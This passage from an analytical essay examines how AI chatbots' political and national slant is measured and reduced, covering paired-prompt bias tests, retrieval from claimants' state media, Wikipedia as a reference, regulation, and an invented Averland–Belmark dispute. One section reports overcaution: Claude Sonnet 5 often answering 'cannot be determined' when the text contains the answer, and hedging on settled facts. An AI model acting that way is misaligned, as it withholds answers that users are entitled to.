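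Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. When GPT-5 graded a sample, the two models agreed on 92 percent of pairs, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise. They disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. An auditor who used GPT-5 as the grader could miss a model that politely avoids helping one side.

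Anthropic also trains for even-handedness by rewarding answers that fit written character traits. One trait is answering in a way that doesn't let a reader tell whether Claude is conservative or liberal. The published scores can't show how much this training helps, because Anthropic doesn't compare versions of a model with and without it.

The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) has about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five ways, from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. A model scores the answers for five faults:

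- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully
- refusing without good reason

Scores run from 0 (no slant) to 1, and even OpenAI's reference answers score above 0. GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower than earlier models. All the models showed the most slant on emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones.

OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure depends heavily on how rarely people discuss politics with ChatGPT. If one response in a thousand concerned a political dispute, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 10 percent of the political ones.

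An outside test by Forum AI gave much worse results. It put more than 3,100 questions about the news, including foreign affairs, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 percent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36 percent contained a factual error. The 90 percent figure combines three kinds of failure, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's estimate, but it shows how much the result depends on what counts as a fault.

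### From parties to states

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's bias test measures slant toward states. OpenAI drew its topics from American party platforms and cultural disputes, and its test excludes web search. It reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, but not which countries benefit. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't assess international politics. In its June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, it used the same 1,350 prompt pairs as before and got results within about a percentage point of those for two earlier models. Anthropic's election checks do include countries around the world, but they test whether Claude searches the web for current information.

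A model can have a strong national slant and get a perfect score on these tests. Averland's two main parties may disagree about the defence budget but both call the flight over the Tarn valley a routine patrol. A model that treated the two parties alike could still take Averland's side against Belmark in every answer.

The paired design carries over well, since it closely resembles a role swap. The main difficulty is scale, because American politics has one main pair of opponents, while eight countries form 28 pairs. Covering 150 topics for every pair of countries in three languages would take 12,600 pairs of prompts for a single type of task. The grader also shouldn't see the countries' names, because they can affect its verdict.

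The type of task matters more when a model is dealing with states than with political parties. If a law student asks for the best legal case for each side of the Tarn dispute, equal effort is a fair standard. If a user asks who fired first, the model should apply the same rules of evidence to both countries, and its answer may well favour one of them.

### Instructions and attribution

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be neutral. In Bladon and Bent's test, this removed a little under half of Qwen's preference, while Salnikov and colleagues found that a similar instruction had small and inconsistent effects. Neither instruction defined neutrality. A more useful one would specify a reference point, for example by telling the model to judge the act as if the two countries had changed places, or to follow the joint commission's log.

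Such instructions apply only in products that include them. Anthropic puts its even-handedness rules in the system prompt of its own chatbot, but companies that build other products on Claude can leave them out. A foreign ministry that buys a tool for writing crisis briefs may therefore get a model with different instructions from the one Anthropic tested.

A chatbot can also attribute each disputed claim to whoever makes it. In the articles that *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* examines, Russian state outlets report about 97 percent support for "reunification" in Crimea's 2014 referendum and dwell on turnout and procedure, while Ukrainian outlets describe an illegitimate annexation under pressure from the Russian military. The chatbot would give both accounts, name their sources, and add that the UN General Assembly declared the referendum invalid by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions.

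Without the vote, that answer would give readers one government's word against another's, and they couldn't tell how few states had backed Russia's position. So a developer who uses attribution still has to make a selection, but of whose views to include instead of which facts to state.

The choice of verb can also create slant. Suppose a recording confirms that Belmark's controllers warned the plane twice. "Belmark says it issued two warnings" is accurate, but it makes an established fact sound like an excuse. Once the evidence is good enough, the chatbot should state the fact directly and cite the recording. Attribution also makes answers longer, and an official with an hour to prepare may read only the first few lines.

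### Comparing answers across languages

A chatbot could also answer the same question in each claimant's language and tell the user where the answers differ. If it gave Belmark 80 percent of the blame in Averland's language and 55 percent in Belmark's, the user would have reason not to rely on either figure. Showing both is better than averaging them, because the average would hide the disagreement and depend on which languages the developer included. Each added language requires another answer, so the amount of computation rises in proportion.

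Agreement between languages doesn't prove neutrality. In Chupilkin's study, the models' answers in Russian and Ukrainian were about 25 points apart, but both favoured Ukraine. Comparing them would reveal the gap but not the shared lean. Whether that lean is a fault depends on the reference point. A model could favour Ukraine because the evidence supports it.

### Pooling the claimants' media

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* also tested a more direct way to bring rival accounts into an answer. It asked four models 720 questions, in English and in the claimants' languages, about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. A search program added to each question the state-media articles closest to it in meaning. In one condition, the program searched only the state media of the country whose language the question used, so a question in Russian about Crimea drew on Russian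 outlets. In the other, it searched the state media of all the claimants together.

The researchers measured how often a model gave the same answer in different languages. They also compared how often its answers matched Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls the territory with how often they matched it in the other claimants' languages. With one country's English-language articles, one of these two match rates was more than twice the other for both Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R.

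Pooling made answers more consistent and narrowed the gap for every model, with both English-language and domestic media. But the pooled conditions had the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, which the researchers treat as a measure of factual accuracy. Compared with no retrieval, agreement with Wikipedia fell in eight of the 16 combinations of model and state-media source, stayed about the same in six and rose in two.

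Pooling doesn't guarantee that each side is equally represented, because the program takes whichever articles best match the question. A government with fifty times as many articles may supply most of those chosen. Reserving the same number of places for each claimant would make the numbers equal, but one state might then get three excellent reports and another three press releases. The models are also old by current standards (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B), and newer ones may weigh conflicting sources better.

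### Is Wikipedia the right standard?

Lower agreement with Wikipedia is weak evidence that pooling made the answers less accurate. The question was which country a territory "belongs to", which could mean who governs it, who has the better legal claim or whom most states recognise. For Crimea, these meanings give different answers. A model that switched from one meaning to another would seem to have made a mistake, even if both answers were defensible.

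Adding Wikipedia articles to the prompt raised models' agreement with Wikipedia in seven of eight settings, but this result is close to circular because it shows that models follow the text in their prompts. The same tendency could explain why they agreed with Wikipedia less when that text came from governments.

Wikipedia also has a viewpoint, despite having many authors. The researchers count it as a single source because its articles follow the same editorial rules and neutrality policy. Its English-language editors have largely ruled out several state outlets, including Russia's RT and China's Global Times, as sources for facts. This is reasonable for an encyclopedia, but it means that agreement with Wikipedia partly measures agreement with the sources its editors trust. Salnikov and colleagues, who took most of their historical events from Wikipedia, warn that it may favour official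 and Western accounts. For example, their data includes American and British viewpoints on the Korean War but no Korean ones.

A fairer test would ask who administers a disputed territory today, which governments claim it, and what courts or UN bodies have decided, instead of asking whom it belongs to. People from either country can check each answer against a record, and a model could answer all three questions correctly without taking a side on ownership.

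### When presenting both sides misleads

Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus". OpenAI likewise penalises one-sided coverage only where more than one legitimate view exists. These conditions are sensible because treating a settled question as open makes the answer wrong. For example, deliberately attacking civilians is illegal whichever state does it, so a model that gave the attacker's justification equal weight would misstate the law.

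Automatically presenting both sides would also reward governments for lying. If a chatbot did this for every disagreement, Belmark's ministry could make any established fact appear disputed by publishing a denial. The Pravda network's output suggests how easily a state's supporters can produce denials.

One of Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 5 may be a warning about too much caution. The test uses short stories about people from different social groups, each followed by a question. Some versions of a story contain the answer and others don't. In one that does, a 22-year-old at a book club can't remember people's names, and the question is who was forgetful. When the story contained the answer, Sonnet 5 was right 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 88.1 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Almost all of the decline came from Sonnet 5 choosing "cannot be determined".

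The test concerns social stereotypes, not states, and Anthropic ran it without a system prompt or extended thinking. Still, the same habit would be serious in a crisis brief. An adviser who gives the model a radar log and asks whose plane crossed the border needs the answer in the log.

In the paired-prompt test, Sonnet 5 acknowledged opposing views nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6. There is no evidence that this increase and the extra caution have the same cause. But Anthropic scores more acknowledgement as better, so a developer who trained a model hard for a high score could make it hedge about settled facts. Adding questions with clear answers to the same test would reveal such hedging.

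Deciding what is settled is difficult, and governments often disagree about it. A developer can at least separate the parts of a dispute. In the Tarn valley dispute, a recording can settle whether Belmark warned the plane. It may remain open whether the warnings justified firing on it, and on that question a fair answer should present more than one view.

### Who should decide?

China's government sets the standard directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the country's image or undermines national unity. They also require developers to make training data more accurate, objective and diverse, but on a question such as Taiwan's status, the rule about national unity prevents services from presenting any view but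 the government's. Such rules may help explain why DeepSeek's R1 described China so favourably, but they don't produce uniform results. Only one of the four Chinese companies' models that Bladon and Bent tested clearly favoured China.

A US executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office issued guidance that December and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The order's examples concern race, sex and diversity programmes, and it has no test of slant toward foreign states. It also allows exceptions for national security systems, where a model would be most likely to advise on a military crisis.

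Government pressure can affect more than the models that agencies buy. Anthropic publicised its even-handedness work while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). Such pressure may help explain why companies have put so much more work into balance between American parties than into balance between states, though it doesn't make Anthropic's even-handedness test a bad one.

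Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and leaves others to judge whether that content is slanted. The official template, from July 2025, covers both pretraining and post-training. It includes a list of the top 10 percent of scraped websites, ranked by how much text they supplied, with a shorter list for small companies. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could impose fines from August 2026, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

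These lists would let outsiders search for state media in training data that companies have never released. But a list of names doesn't show how much text each site supplied, and it would miss most of the state text copied onto other sites. Disclosure also doesn't reduce slant by itself, since a developer can accurately summarize a badly slanted corpus.

Developers' own policies are the most detailed standards available. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes its chatbot's system prompt and its test. But a company can change its policy whenever it likes, and people in Belmark have no say in a policy written in San Francisco.

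A panel with members from several countries could give them one. It might work like Community Notes on the social network X, which adds a note to a post only if people who usually disagree both find the note helpful. Suppose 100 people in each country judge whether a sentence about the downed plane is fair:

| Sentence | Averland: fair | Belmark: fair | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
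| "Belmark attacked a patrol plane." | 95% | 15% | 55% | 15% |
| "A spy plane came down after ignoring warnings." | 10% | 92% | 51% | 10% |
| "Belmark shot down an unarmed plane after two unanswered warnings." | 76% | 71% | 73.5% | 71% |

In this invented example, ranking by the lower of the two countries' scores selects the third sentence, and neither country can win by voting as a bloc. Unlike an overall average, this rule also works when one country has more panel members than the other.

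The same rule would fail on facts that one side dislikes. If 95 percent of the Averland group but only 20 percent of the Belmark group accepted the joint commission's count of who fired first, the panel would reject an accurate sentence. Panel members may also be unable to speak freely. For example, a Russian who called the invasion of Ukraine illegal could go to prison. A workable panel would therefore vote on wording but decide facts by published rules of evidence. It would include members from countries outside the dispute and allow confidential votes. It should also publish its dissents, so a reader in Belmark can see which objections the majority rejected and why.
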